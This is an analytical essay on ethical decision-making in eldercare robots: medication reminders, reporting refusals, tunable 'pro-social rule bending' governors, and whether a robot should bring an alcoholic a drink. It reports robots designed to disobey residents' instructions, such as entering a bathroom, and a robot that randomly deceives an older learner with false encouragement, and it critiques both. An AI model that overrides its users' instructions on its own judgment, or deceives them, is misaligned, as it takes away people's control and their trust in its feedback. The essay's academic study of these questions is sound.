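Later, ETHEL returns with a second reminder. A doctor has said that the man will soon be in a lot of pain if he doesn't take the medicine now. He is still preoccupied and ignores the robot. Accepting another delay would now violate the duty to prevent harm. ETHEL explains this to him, gets no sign that he agrees, and goes to tell a nurse. Then it returns to its charging corner because its batteries are running low.

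Anderson and Anderson stress that ETHEL uses its principle to pick the best action available. A system that only checks whether an action is permissible could stop a robot from doing wrong, but it wouldn't make the robot go and find a nurse.

The story also shows that the robot's decision depends on whether an effect is labelled a benefit or a harm. The man hasn't refused the drug, and his wishes don't seem to have changed between the two reminders. At the first, missing the medicine deprives him of some comfort, which counts as a benefit. At the second, it will soon cause him pain, which counts as harm, and even a little harm is enough for a report. Comfort and pain are arguably two ends of one scale, so if a doctor described the same drug as "for comfort" throughout, the robot might never call the nurse.

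A human carer would probably also have waited for a pause in the conversation. ETHEL apparently explains the man's medical situation in front of his companions, and the Andersons don't consider whether he would want them to hear it.

### A robot that warns before it reports

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, implemented part of this story in simulation and on a real robot. The robot can take six actions: charge its battery, remind the patient about a medicine and bring it, engage a patient who has been still for too long, warn the patient that it will notify the supervisor, notify the supervisor, or go and look for a task.

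Seven duties govern these actions. The robot should keep its commitments, stay ready for work, prevent harm to the patient, do the patient good, avoid leaving the patient without interaction, respect the patient's autonomy, and prevent long periods of immobility. The robot represents the situation as ten true-or-false conditions, such as "low battery", "refused medication" and "ignored warning". A decision tree converts these conditions into a score for every action on every duty. The software derived this tree from examples supplied by the project's ethicist. A learned principle with ten clauses then sorts the actions by comparing them in pairs.

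When a dose falls due, the robot first reminds the patient. In the scores that *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz) gives for that moment, reminding is the only action that keeps the robot's commitments. The scores are quite different once the patient has refused. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) gives them for a robot that has a full battery and has already reminded the patient. The table lists the actions from best to worst and leaves out two duties, interaction and immobility, on which every action scores zero.

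| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Warning the patient ranks above notifying the supervisor because the two differ only in autonomy, which a warning damages less. Notifying ranks above looking for a task under a clause that requires an advantage of at least 1 in preventing harm and allows a disadvantage of up to 2 in doing good and up to 4 in autonomy. Notifying meets these conditions. Looking for a task ranks above charging because it does the patient more good. The robot therefore warns the patient first and notifies the supervisor if the warning gets no positive response.

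The order of the actions below warning is less stable. When the battery is low, charging scores 2 for readiness, and one clause then ranks charging above looking for a task while another ranks them the other way round. Under the definition Liao and colleagues use, neither is preferable to the other. This doesn't affect the robot's choice here, since warning still comes first, but there was the same kind of problem with MedEthEx's clauses over the extra morphine, where it mattered much more.

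None of the ten conditions records which medicine the patient has refused, so a refused vitamin pill and a refused heart tablet produce the same table and the same warning. Nao's supervisor, by contrast, had to estimate the harm from each missed dose. The later robot has a wider range of actions than Nao but uses a cruder test for when a missed dose is worth reporting. A designer could fix this by adding a condition such as "missing this dose is dangerous".

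Liao and colleagues also enable the robot to explain its choice. If someone asks why it didn't go and charge, it can answer that preventing harm mattered more than staying ready, even though its choice somewhat reduced the patient's autonomy. The explanation leaves out the duty to do good because warning and charging score equally on it.

The same method can handle conflicting information. In their example, the robot's sensors indicate that the battery is both low and full. A report that the battery is behaving abnormally undermines the "full" reading, so the robot concludes that the battery is low. A similar check would be useful for medicines, for instance when the log shows that a patient has taken a tablet but the tablet is still in its compartment. It would be harder to apply to "refused medication". ETHEL's resident said "later", and somebody has to decide whether that counts as a refusal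 before the robot can look up any scores.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its answers, without first defining intelligence. The Andersons apply this idea to ethics. In their Ethical Turing Test, a program and an ethicist respond to the same dilemmas, and the program passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's.

Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered four kinds of dilemma: reminding patients about medicines, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and taking control of a car from its driver. The ethicists agreed with GenEth's principles in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88 per cent. All five agreed with the program on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

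One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with every answer. Without that person, the rate falls to 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent, and the individual rates range from 75 to 89 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases the program had learned from. The overall rate therefore reflects both whether outside ethicists accept the verdicts in the training data and how well the program handles new cases.

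The five ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx addresses. The Andersons had earlier believed that their verdicts reflected a consensus. Most of the ethicists supported those verdicts, but less uniformly than in the other fields. The Andersons find it reassuring that the disagreement was greatest here, because they think machines are less likely to work in such a sensitive area. But a reminder robot comes close to this area, since its patients are also refusing something a doctor has recommended.

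This agreement shows that the rule isn't eccentric. If outside ethicists had often rejected its answers, that would have been a good reason to keep it out of a care home. But a rate of 88 per cent doesn't show how serious the other 12 per cent are, and the test leaves out much of the robot's job. The Andersons expect that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would raise agreement. They are probably right, but a robot in a dayroom isn't given a description of the situation and has to work out for itself whether a man is refusing his tablet or just hasn't heard.

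Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to using ethicists' intuitions at all. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details influenced people's moral intuitions, and argue that professional ethicists do no better than anyone else. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they cite examines whether ethicists behave consistently with their beliefs and doesn't test their intuitions. Still, if five ethicists share a bias, a program that shares it will score higher on the test.

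Hooker and Kim also object to how the Andersons score autonomy. Suppose a company could benefit 10,000 shareholders by sending an innocent manager to prison. Hooker and Kim say the program would need to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to prevent this, but only −2 if there were one shareholder. This would be a serious problem if GenEth added up its scores, but it doesn't. A clause can set a limit on violations of autonomy that no amount of benefit overrides, if an ethicist supplies a case that calls for one. Hooker and Kim's underlying complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the scores record that notifying takes away some of a patient's autonomy but don't show what the patient has lost or what would make the loss acceptable.

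### Who decides what counts as harm

For Nao, the most important entry is whether skipping a drug would do no harm or some harm, because any harm is enough for a report. A cautious physician has reason to enter "some" for almost every drug, since few prescribed drugs can be skipped with no possible ill effect, and a physician who entered "none" might have to defend that later. The robot would then report nearly every refusal, and the protection for autonomy in clause 3 would hardly ever apply.

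The physician also enters the greatest harm that could occur, but not how likely it is. Missing one dose of a blood thinner could lead to a stroke but usually doesn't. Entering "considerable" wouldn't show that a stroke is unlikely, and entering "none" would be false. Anderson and Anderson treat time and probability as factors that affect the scores, and leave them to the parts of a system that supply those scores. Nao's software accounts for time but not probability, so the physician has to allow for probability when choosing which harm value to enter.

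The five entries also don't cover a run of missed doses. Skipping a cholesterol tablet once does no noticeable harm, but skipping it for a year might. If the physician enters "none", the robot could stay silent all year, and if the physician enters "some", it will report the first miss. A separate instruction, such as reporting a week of missed doses, would solve this more simply than a finer scale.

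The patient's own estimate doesn't appear anywhere. Some people would put up with a lot of pain to keep a clear head, and for them a missed painkiller is hardly a loss. The patient and physician could fill in the entries together, which would take a few minutes and might settle some disagreements before the robot had to act on them. Another approach, used in a later simulated robot, is to make the values adjustable.

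### When reminders become pressure

A reminder gives a patient information if they haven't heard it before or have forgotten it, so even a tenth reminder may inform someone with a failing memory. But once a competent patient has heard the reminder and declined the dose, further reminders can work only by wearing them down, which is a mild form of paternalism.

Under Nao's method, the case for another reminder gets stronger the longer the patient refuses, because the harm grows with the delay. This is awkward, since a patient who has said no all day has probably thought about it, which is some evidence that the refusal is considered. The robot could reasonably interrupt again if it had something new to say, for example that the pain is likely to return within the hour. Otherwise, it should probably leave the patient in peace and decide only whether to report.

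The value-driven robot stops reminding the patient after a refusal, but it doesn't score nagging as a violation of autonomy. Reminding scores zero for autonomy both before and after the refusal. It falls to the bottom of the robot's list because it no longer keeps a commitment and does nothing else for the patient.

Instead of reminding the patient, this robot warns them that it will notify the supervisor. The warning is honest and gives the patient a chance to explain. It also puts pressure on them, because a patient who dreads a lecture from the nurse may take the tablet to avoid one. The wording matters. "Take it or I'll tell the nurse" is a threat, whereas "I need to let the nurse know that you've decided against it. Is there anything you'd like me to add?" leaves the decision with the patient. The robot can't distinguish between them because its table has a single score for warning.

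### Reporting a competent adult's refusal

Whether a report breaches privacy depends largely on who receives it. In a care home, the nurse in charge of medicines would normally expect to hear about a refused dose and would write it in the patient's chart. At home, the report might go to the patient's daughter, and the medicine might be an antidepressant he has never mentioned to her.

GenEth's rule gives notifying the same autonomy score in both situations, and it has no separate duty to protect privacy. Anderson and Anderson recognize the problem in another design, complaining in *Machine Ethics* that a reminder system gives the impression that it violates a woman's privacy by watching her. GenEth could learn the distinction if an ethicist gave it two cases with identical scores but opposite verdicts, one with the nurse and one with the daughter. The contradiction would prompt the ethicist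 to add a new consideration, as one did for the patient who didn't respond.

Reporting refusals can also make the robot's log less accurate. A resident who learns that the robot immediately tells the nurse when he says "no" can say "yes" and throw the tablet away. The log then records a dose he never took, and the next decision about his medicines is based on a false record. A robot that accepted some refusals without telling anyone might get more truthful answers about other doses.

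Consent is a better basis for reporting than a score. Hooker and Kim define a violation of autonomy as interference with a person's plan of action, and they treat plans as conditional, with each action tied to the reasons for taking it. If someone has given informed consent to interference under particular conditions, their plan already allows for it, so interfering under those conditions doesn't violate their autonomy. The robot could therefore ask the patient on its first day which medicines it may report on, to whom, and after how long. A patient might want the nurse to know about a missed heart tablet within the hour but not want anyone to be told about a missed sleeping pill.

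The agreement has to be voluntary, which is doubtful if a care home offers a room only to people who accept the robot. Patients may also change their minds. Suppose a man agreed in January that the robot could report missed heart tablets, but in March he refuses one and asks the robot not to report it. If he is competent, his present wish should normally prevail, as it would if he withdrew consent to a treatment. But he may have made the agreement because he knows that he refuses his tablets when his mood is low, and wanted someone to find out when that happened. The robot should have asked him in January what to do if he later objected.

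## A medication robot whose ethical character can be adjusted

Nao's physician could change each drug's estimated harm and benefit, but not the rule that weighed them against the patient's autonomy. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), Ramanayake and Nallur, computer scientists at University College Dublin, describe a simulated reminder robot whose owner can also adjust how it weighs such considerations. They argue that moral expectations vary too much from place to place for one set of values to suit every robot.

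In this version of the reminder dilemma, the resident snoozes the first reminder and acknowledges the second. He doesn't refuse the drug, but the robot detects that he hasn't taken it. The robot can then remind him again, log the missed dose, or alert an off-site care worker.

Ramanayake and Nallur treat recording as favouring the resident's autonomy and alerting as favouring his wellbeing. The two options differ less than this suggests, because the care worker reads the log several times a week and so finds out either way. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) warns that residents could feel watched by staff through the robot if it passes on information about their health without their consent. Both an alert and a log that staff read days later could have this effect.

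### When the robot may break a rule

The robot has an ethical governor, software that checks or ranks proposed actions on moral grounds before the robot carries them out. The governor starts from two fixed rules. The robot must not disobey the resident's instructions, and it must alert the care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine.

It then scores each possible action for autonomy and for wellbeing. Alerting the care worker lowers the autonomy score as much as disobeying the resident does. Recording gets a positive autonomy score, on the assumption that the resident meant to skip the dose. Each follow-up after the first reminder scores worse than the one before. The wellbeing score falls as the drug becomes more important and as missed doses accumulate.

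Next, the governor consults a library of cases. For each case, a practitioner with more than ten years' experience in care homes said whether an action was acceptable in a given situation, and whether that judgement was for the sake of autonomy or wellbeing. The software finds the cases most similar to the present one and returns the practitioner's judgements. It also logs which cases it used, so a nurse who disagrees with a decision can find the judgement behind it and change it, which nobody could do with the 54 weights in METHAD.

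If the rules and the library agree, the robot follows the rules. If the practitioner would accept an action that the rules forbid, the robot's character decides. The owner sets this character with three numbers, one each for autonomy, wellbeing and willingness to take risks. The robot may break the rule only if the action passes three tests:

1. The value that the practitioner had in mind scores at least (10 − C)/10, where C is the robot's setting for that value.
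2. The other value scores at least (C − 10)/10, where C is the setting for that other value.
3. The greatest expected risk is no more than (e^(r/4.17) − 1)/10, where r is the risk setting.

The risk limit rises from about 0.03 at a setting of 1 to 0.23 at 5 and 1.0 at 10, so the limit for a robot in the middle of the range is much closer to the cautious end than to the bold one. The governor can also reject an action that the rules require if the practitioner opposed it and the action would do too much damage to the value at stake.

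Ramanayake and Nallur call this pro-social rule bending, adapting a term from the management researcher Elizabeth Morrison. The agent must break the rule on purpose, and someone else must benefit. A nurse who lets a frightened patient's husband stay past visiting hours fits this definition, but one who skips the paperwork to get home early does not. In *Immune moral models?*, Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2022) asked people whether they would keep COVID-19 vaccines for a high-risk group, as the rule required, or give a few to social influencers for a greater overall benefit. Neither strict rule-following nor utilitarianism fully explained the answers. In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) propose a similar ability for care-home robots, which they call "intelligent disobedience".

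The Dublin team first tried the idea on a robot that follows an elderly resident around the house and watches for signs of cognitive decline. In the simulation in Ramanayake and Nallur's *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, the resident tells the robot not to follow them into the bathroom. When the resident never came out, a robot that only obeyed rules waited outside indefinitely. A utilitarian robot went in more than two hours into the simulation, and the rule-bending robot after about 21 minutes. But when the resident was merely slow, the rule-bending robot walked in on them at the same point and achieved nothing, a failure its designers acknowledge. A robot that can't see through a door will sometimes break a rule needlessly, and how often it should risk that depends on how much the resident minds.

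### Character as a set of numbers

Virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, asks what a person of good character would do rather than what the rules require or which action has the best consequences. Ramanayake and Nallur take two ideas from it. The first is that people learn to act well by watching those who already do, which is why they include the practitioner's library. The second is that people with a settled character behave fairly predictably even where no rule covers the situation, which is why they include the settings.

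The robot's settings only loosely resemble virtues such as honesty and compassion. A wellbeing setting of 4 is only a preference, and a risk setting of 10 would be recklessness in many sickrooms, which Aristotle counted as a vice. A virtuous nurse also knows when to be bold and when to be careful, but the robot has the same risk setting for a vitamin pill as for a heart tablet. Any practical wisdom the system has comes mostly from the practitioner.

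### A missed painkiller and a missed dose of insulin

The drug's impact runs from 1 to 3. Ramanayake and Nallur give painkillers as an example of 1, blood pressure tablets of 2 and insulin of 3, the level for drugs where one missed dose can be fatal. The governor uses the impact and the number of earlier missed doses to choose a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that spreads probability over the possible wellbeing scores. With shape α and scale β, and shifted so that the lowest score is −1, the curve peaks at

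(α − 1) × β − 1.

If the resident has missed no earlier dose, (α − 1) × β is about 0.48 for a painkiller and 0.03 for insulin. The most likely wellbeing score for recording the missed dose is therefore about −0.52 for a painkiller and −0.97 for insulin.

Suppose the practitioner would accept recording, for the sake of autonomy. Wellbeing is then the other value, and its score must be at least (C − 10)/10, where C is the wellbeing setting. The painkiller passes at a setting of 4, where the limit is −0.6, but narrowly fails at 5, where the limit is −0.5. Insulin would pass only at a setting of 0.3 or lower. The bathroom robot's settings ran from 1 to 10, so no character on that scale could quietly record a missed dose of insulin, even if the library recommended it.

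A good feature of the design is that no amount of autonomy can compensate for a wellbeing score below the limit. This avoids Scheutz's objection to moral utility functions, which was that a large enough sum of minor considerations could outweigh a grave one. But the limit protects a patient only if the score reflects what the patient stands to lose.

### Four characters and six cases

Ramanayake and Nallur ran the simulation with three levels of drug impact, each with either zero or two earlier missed doses. In every run, the simulated resident snoozed and then falsely acknowledged each reminder until the robot stopped. They compared four robot characters. Two favoured autonomy, one very cautious and the other willing to take risks. A third had moderate settings and leaned slightly towards autonomy, and the fourth favoured wellbeing and was willing to take risks.

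| Drug and earlier missed doses | Autonomy, cautious | Autonomy, bold | Moderate | Wellbeing, bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, none | keeps asking | asks twice more, then records | asks twice more, then records | asks once more, then alerts |
| Blood pressure tablet, none | asks twice more, then alerts | asks twice more, then alerts | asks twice more, then alerts | alerts at once |
| Insulin, none | alerts at once | alerts at once | alerts at once | alerts at once |
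| Painkiller, two | keeps asking | asks once more, then records | keeps asking | alerts at once |
| Blood pressure tablet, two | alerts at once | alerts at once | alerts at once | alerts at once |
| Insulin, two | alerts at once | alerts at once | alerts at once | alerts at once |

The practitioner would have recorded the missed painkiller in both cases and alerted the care worker in the other four. As the table shows, even the characters with extreme settings stayed close to that advice, because a robot can't break a rule unless the library supports doing so. All four characters eventually alerted the care worker about the blood pressure tablet and the insulin, although three of them asked twice more before reporting a first missed blood pressure tablet. The painkiller was the only medicine for which the settings determined whether the robot sent an alert.

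The cautious robot was supposed to value autonomy, yet it never stopped asking about the painkiller. Recording carried more risk than its character allowed, and the practitioner opposed an alert, so it could only follow up. The moderate robot did the same once the resident had missed two earlier doses. It rejected recording because of the harm to his wellbeing and alerting because of the harm to his autonomy. Each judgement is reasonable alone, but together they make the robot pester the resident indefinitely. The governor lowers the autonomy score with every follow-up, but apparently not by enough to make the robot stop. A limit of two follow-ups would have prevented this, provided that the designers also specified what the robot should do next.

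### What ethicists and users made of it

Two ethicists rated every robot in every case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Their 48 ratings average 4.1. The only rating below 3 was a 2, which the second ethicist gave the moderate robot that kept asking about the painkiller. The first ethicist gave the same behaviour a 3.

These ratings are hard to interpret because Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to take into account each robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion. A high mark could mean that the robot did the right thing or that it did what its settings implied. When the resident had missed two earlier blood pressure tablets, all four robots alerted the care worker at once, yet the second ethicist gave the two robots set to favour autonomy a 3, the moderate one a 4 and the one set to favour wellbeing a 5. The ethicist explained that robots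 with such a strong preference for autonomy should have overridden the expert. The ethicist was therefore judging whether each robot acted in line with its settings, since the resident's blood pressure was the same in all four cases.

The evidence is also limited. One practitioner supplied the library, two people rated the results, and no resident took part. Real residents might behave differently, for example by taking the tablet after the second reminder, lying more convincingly or unplugging the robot.

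Nallur presented the method at FEAR (2025), a Manchester workshop on formal approaches to ethical robots. The slides, Ramanayake and Nallur's *A Virtuous Care-Robot?*, report a later study with care workers and older adults in which a person controlled the robot behind the scenes. On average, trust rose significantly more for robots that bent rules. Participants were highly satisfied with the robots' explanations, but these had less effect on trust. The result is encouraging at most, because the slides don't give the number of participants or the size of the effects.

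They also report that the robot performed better in situations outside its library as the team added cases, especially varied ones, but what it learned from one dilemma transferred poorly to others. A library of cases about missed tablets would therefore be a bad guide to a request for extra morphine. The care home would also need a practitioner's judgements about morphine requests, and practitioners would probably disagree more about those.

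### Why pain counts for so little

Ramanayake and Nallur give painkillers the lowest impact because, by their definition, missing one brings no substantial health benefit or harm. This may be true of an occasional tablet for a stiff knee, but it is false for Scheutz's patient, who was in excruciating pain, and doubtful for the woman recovering from her hip operation. If pain keeps her in bed, she will recover more slowly and have a higher risk of a blood clot.

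The governor uses the drug's impact and the number of missed doses, but has no separate entry for how much the resident is suffering. A painkiller taken for agony therefore starts with the same score of −0.52 as one taken for a mild ache.

Somebody could enter a higher impact for a patient in severe pain. If they entered 2, the governor would score the painkiller like a blood pressure tablet, and the library would presumably return similar advice. Every character would then eventually alert the care worker, including the three that had recorded the missed painkiller or kept asking about it. So the person who classifies the drug can have more influence than the person who chooses the robot's character, much as the physician's estimate of harm largely determined what Nao reported.

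Reclassifying the drug would also get round a limitation that Ramanayake and Nallur describe. Suppose a care home wanted the robot to alert staff immediately about a missed painkiller, but to follow up twice about a missed blood pressure tablet and then only record it. No combination of character settings can produce this, because a robot whose settings give wellbeing enough weight to report the painkiller will also report the tablet, which has the higher impact. Their example is abstract, but many people near the end of life would want this, since pain relief matters far more than blood pressure to someone with a few weeks to live.

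The assumption that the resident skipped the dose on purpose is just as important. He said he would take it, and he may have changed his mind, but he may also have forgotten, dropped the tablet or failed to open the packet because his hands hurt. In those cases, recording the missed dose doesn't support his autonomy, and he goes without a drug he wanted. The robot could ask, "Did you decide not to take it, or would you like some help?" That would resolve more than any of the settings, but none of the robot's three actions includes asking.

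### Choosing a moral theory instead of a character

In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues also use a library of cases, but they let the operator pick a moral theory. Their robot, a Nao, helps an older adult practise sorting pills. When the person makes a mistake, the robot can point it out or offer false encouragement to keep them from giving up.

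The library has separate sets of cases for utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, virtue ethics and the ethics of care. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* explains that the ethics of care treats care as a relationship more than a set of tasks. Chen and colleagues built these five sets from the answers of 22 ethics experts, and a sixth, "folk morality", from the answers of 100 people to an online survey. Each case records whether the person is sorting acceptably or poorly, whether they are calm or frustrated, and the probability of each action according to the survey.

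The robot finds the case that matches the situation under the chosen theory, then picks an action at random using those probabilities. In Chen and colleagues' example, the operator has chosen utilitarianism, and the person is calm and doing acceptably but has just made a mistake. The robot happens to select deception and performs a happy gesture.

If the robot picks among the experts' answers at random, it will behave inconsistently whenever they disagree. Suppose, with invented figures, that seven of ten experts would tell the truth and three would deceive. The robot would then deceive the person about three times in ten, which none of the experts recommended. Someone learning to sort pills needs reliable feedback, because if the robot responds to a mistake with a happy gesture in training, the person may later repeat that mistake when filling the weekly pill box. *Toward Ethical Robotic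 Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022), which reports the surveys, found that most of the frameworks gave reasons for caution about deceiving an older adult in this task. Always following the majority would be more consistent with that caution.

Chen and colleagues had not yet tested the system on physical robots when they described it. They do not have to decide which theory is correct, but somebody still has to choose one before the training session starts. Lindner's HERA software can at least show where the principles disagree.

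A newer paper, *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* by Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, recommends the Agent-Deed-Consequence model. This model weighs a person's character, the quality of the action and its likely results together instead of selecting among theories. They consider it vital that a robot can determine when it may responsibly dispense medication that a patient has not requested. Their pilot study, with 11 older adults and 9 family carers, concerned conversation and emotional support, so it provides no evidence about how the model would work for decisions about medication.

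### Who chooses the settings

There is a reasonable case for letting care homes adjust their robots. A rehabilitation unit whose patients go home in a fortnight may want to hear about every missed dose, while long-term residents may want the staff to leave them alone. A robot that can't be adjusted still follows values, which its manufacturer chose. In *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots* (2022), Ramanayake and Nallur stress that a robot's way of resolving conflicts should be explicit, so that its behaviour surprises nobody. They expect care homes to check whether a robot fits their principles before deploying it.

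But a care home could choose the robot's character to suit its own interests. Alerts take up staff time, and Ramanayake and Nallur point out that an unnecessary one can draw a care worker away from someone who needs help more. A home that is short of night staff could choose the bold autonomy character, get no alerts about missed painkillers, and tell families that it respects residents' choices. A home that fears lawsuits could choose the wellbeing character and have the robot report everyone. Both homes would be presenting a financial decision as an ethical one, and a resident who is in pain or wants privacy would have no say in it.

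The library offers some protection, since the robot can't override the rules without the practitioner's support, whatever its character. However, Ramanayake and Nallur present editing the library as the second way to tune the robot when the character settings aren't enough. A manager who controls both the settings and the library could therefore use those edits to remove this protection.

Some differences between homes seem harmless, such as whether the robot follows up once or twice, but homes should not decide for themselves whether severe pain counts as harm. A regulator could require every robot to alert someone about certain missed drugs and about untreated severe pain, and leave the rest adjustable. Before residents move in, the home could also explain the settings to them and their families in plain words, such as "If you miss a painkiller, nobody will come", instead of only telling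 them that the wellbeing setting is 4.

Older people may want control over a care robot's decisions as well as information about them. *The ethics of inherent trust in care robots for the elderly* reports a survey in which ten of the twelve elderly respondents wanted to be able to change how a care robot made decisions, and the other two were undecided. The sample is small, but the responses fit the argument for adjustable robots at least as well as a care home's preferences do. *Machine ethics in care* considers making the robot a "moral avatar" of the person it looks after. If the settings are meant to respect values that differ from place to place, it is hard to see why they should be chosen only for a care home as a whole, when its residents' values differ just as much.

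## A patient asks for a drink against medical advice: whose values the robot should follow

A care robot that took its settings from its patient would sometimes have to act against medical advice. The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that studies the design and regulation of robots, asked the public about two such cases, and Robohub published the results in *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015).

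Emma is 68, an alcoholic, and too frail to cook or fetch things, so a care robot does both for her at home. Her doctor advises her to stop drinking because alcohol will make her condition worse, but she orders the robot to bring her a drink. Jack is 42 and severely obese. He recently had a stroke, can't move his right side and needs help with meals. His doctor has recommended a healthy diet to lower the risk of another stroke, but Jack tells his robot to bring him junk food.

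Neither Emma nor Jack is asking for treatment, so the rule that a patient can't demand a treatment doesn't obviously apply. If Emma could walk to the cupboard, she would pour the drink herself, and her doctor could disapprove but not stop her. The Court of Appeal treated food as part of JJ's care because carers had to put it in his mouth, but Jack can presumably eat with his left hand once the food is in front of him.

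Refusing the drink isn't always safe either. A heavy drinker who stops suddenly can have seizures, so doctors often manage withdrawal with medication and supervision. A robot that enforced the advice to stop drinking by cutting off all alcohol overnight could put Emma in hospital.

### How ownership changed people's answers

Poll participants said whether the robot should never, sometimes, often or always obey. They answered once assuming the patient owned the robot and once assuming someone else did, such as a hospital or a relative.

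Across the 325 responses, ownership made a large difference in both cases. More than three-quarters of respondents wanted the robot to obey at least some of the time when the patient owned it, but fewer than half did when someone else owned it. The share answering "always" was much lower when someone else owned the robot, while the shares answering "sometimes" and "often" were about the same. Almost half of those who thought a patient's own robot should always obey thought one owned by someone else never should.

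Respondents split evenly when asked directly whether the decision should depend on who owns the robot. This result is compatible with their earlier answers, although the initiative contrasts the two. The half who think ownership should matter could account for the whole shift in those answers.

The poll is weak evidence of public opinion in general. It was open to anyone who visited the Open Roboethics initiative's website, and Robohub, a robotics news site, ran the same invitation. Most respondents were probably interested in robots, and few had likely been in Emma's position. The invitation, *Should ownership influence decision making of a care robot?*, also described what the poll was testing. It quoted a respondent to an earlier poll on self-driving cars, who said, "I bought the car. It should protect me," so people read an argument for owners' rights just before they answered.

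"Sometimes" is ambiguous too, since it could mean a glass of wine with dinner or giving in after an argument. One respondent suggested a mode in which the robot refuses once or twice and then obeys. Another wanted the patient and the doctor to go through the programming together.

Some respondents argued that people may do what they like with their own property. If ownership decided the question, Emma would get her drink if she could afford her own robot but might not if she depended on a hospital's, even though her health and her ability to decide would be the same. Lending her a robot doesn't entitle the hospital to make that choice for her, just as lending someone a wheelchair doesn't entitle it to decide whether they go to the pub.

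Ownership matters more as a clue to what people have agreed to. Emma would have accepted some refusals in advance if a clinic had lent her the robot as part of a treatment programme for alcoholics that she had joined, but none if her daughter had given it to her for her birthday and nobody had mentioned drink. An owner who wants the robot to refuse should tell Emma before she comes to depend on it.

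### A device as its user's proxy

The philosopher Jason Millar gives a reason to consider more than who owns the robot. In medicine, a moral proxy is a person, often a relative, who makes decisions for a patient who can't make them. An ideal proxy conveys only what the patient would want. In *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015), Millar argues that a device can also be a moral proxy for its user. He rejects the common view that devices are morally neutral and that only the people around them deserve moral scrutiny.

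Millar's main example is Jane, a fictional patient with an implanted defibrillator, which shocks her heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. It once saved her life with seven series of shocks, each jolt roughly like a kick from a horse. Towards the end of her life, Jane might no longer want that. The device will try to resuscitate her only if it is on. Choosing either setting answers a moral question about her life, and the device acts as a proxy for whoever made the choice. If the setting isn't what Jane wants and she can't change it, the design is paternalistic towards her, even if no engineer intended that. Millar therefore considers it an ethical requirement that the device can be switched off.

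By the same reasoning, a manufacturer whose robots never fetch alcohol has made Emma's decision for her, and the robot in her kitchen acts as the manufacturer's proxy. If a hospital chose the setting, the robot acts for the hospital. Millar holds that the choice belongs to the person whose life is directly at risk. That person is Emma, so on his view it should make no difference who paid for the robot, though this mattered to many respondents.

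Millar goes further, arguing that leaving users out of such a decision is always paternalistic, even if the setting matches their wishes. By that definition, a robot set at the factory to bring Emma every drink she asks for would be paternalistic too. That definition is too broad, because nobody has overridden her wishes for her own good. The manufacturer has made a decision that was hers to make, but this is a smaller fault than overriding her.

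He also considers the objection that patients could harm themselves if they controlled such settings. He accepts safeguards against accidents, but thinks that putting a gatekeeper between competent patients and their deliberate choices may be as objectionable as putting one between patients and their human proxies. His argument seems right for Jane, who has to make one considered decision, but it is harder to apply to Emma, who may deliberately want a drink each evening and regret it the next day.

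Millar concedes that his article does not settle how engineers should put this into practice. His dissertation, *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making*, develops a tool for analysing designs and begins to sort out which decisions people may delegate to machines.

### Autonomy ahead of safety

The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper ranked the values that a companion robot for frail older people should serve. They worked on ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot for this role. The Care-O-bot is an upright machine that fetches, carries and gives reminders. The project's intended users live alone and can still make their own decisions.

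Sorell and Draper list six values. Autonomy is being able to set goals in life and choose the means to them. Independence is being able to carry out those goals without other people's permission, help or money. The others are enablement (access to the means), safety, privacy and social contact. Sorell and Draper rank autonomy first, ahead of safety and social contact.

Their argument starts from how people treat younger adults. A man of 45 may eat badly and keep company his family dislikes, and their disapproval doesn't settle what he should do. Treating a woman of 85 differently would require showing that age makes her less able to run her own life. Weak legs and a poor memory for names don't show that, since nobody overrules younger people for having them. The norms of ordinary adult life should therefore extend into old age, with the robot making up for what the body can no longer do.

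The distinction between autonomy and independence applies well to Emma, who can still decide to have a drink but can no longer get one without help. If the robot refuses, her frailty deprives her of a choice that a healthier alcoholic would still have.

Sorell and Draper allow exceptions to respecting the user's autonomy. A robot that can lift its user must not drop them off a balcony, even if they ask. The user might conceivably be competent to ask for this, but the robot couldn't normally tell. It should also stop what it is doing if the user falls or their vital signs suddenly change, and it may sometimes have to report a fall against the user's wishes. But minor harm isn't enough to outweigh autonomy, and even fairly serious harm may not be if the person can tolerate and survive it. Someone who would rather have a week of bruises than use a walking frame should be able to switch off the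 robot's reminders to use one.

Social contact ranks lower because it is good only if the person wants it, and with people they choose. Otherwise, Sorell and Draper say, it may just empower busybodies. They also think a robot should not normally pass information about its user to outsiders. On that view, Emma's robot could bring her wine without telling her doctor or her daughter.

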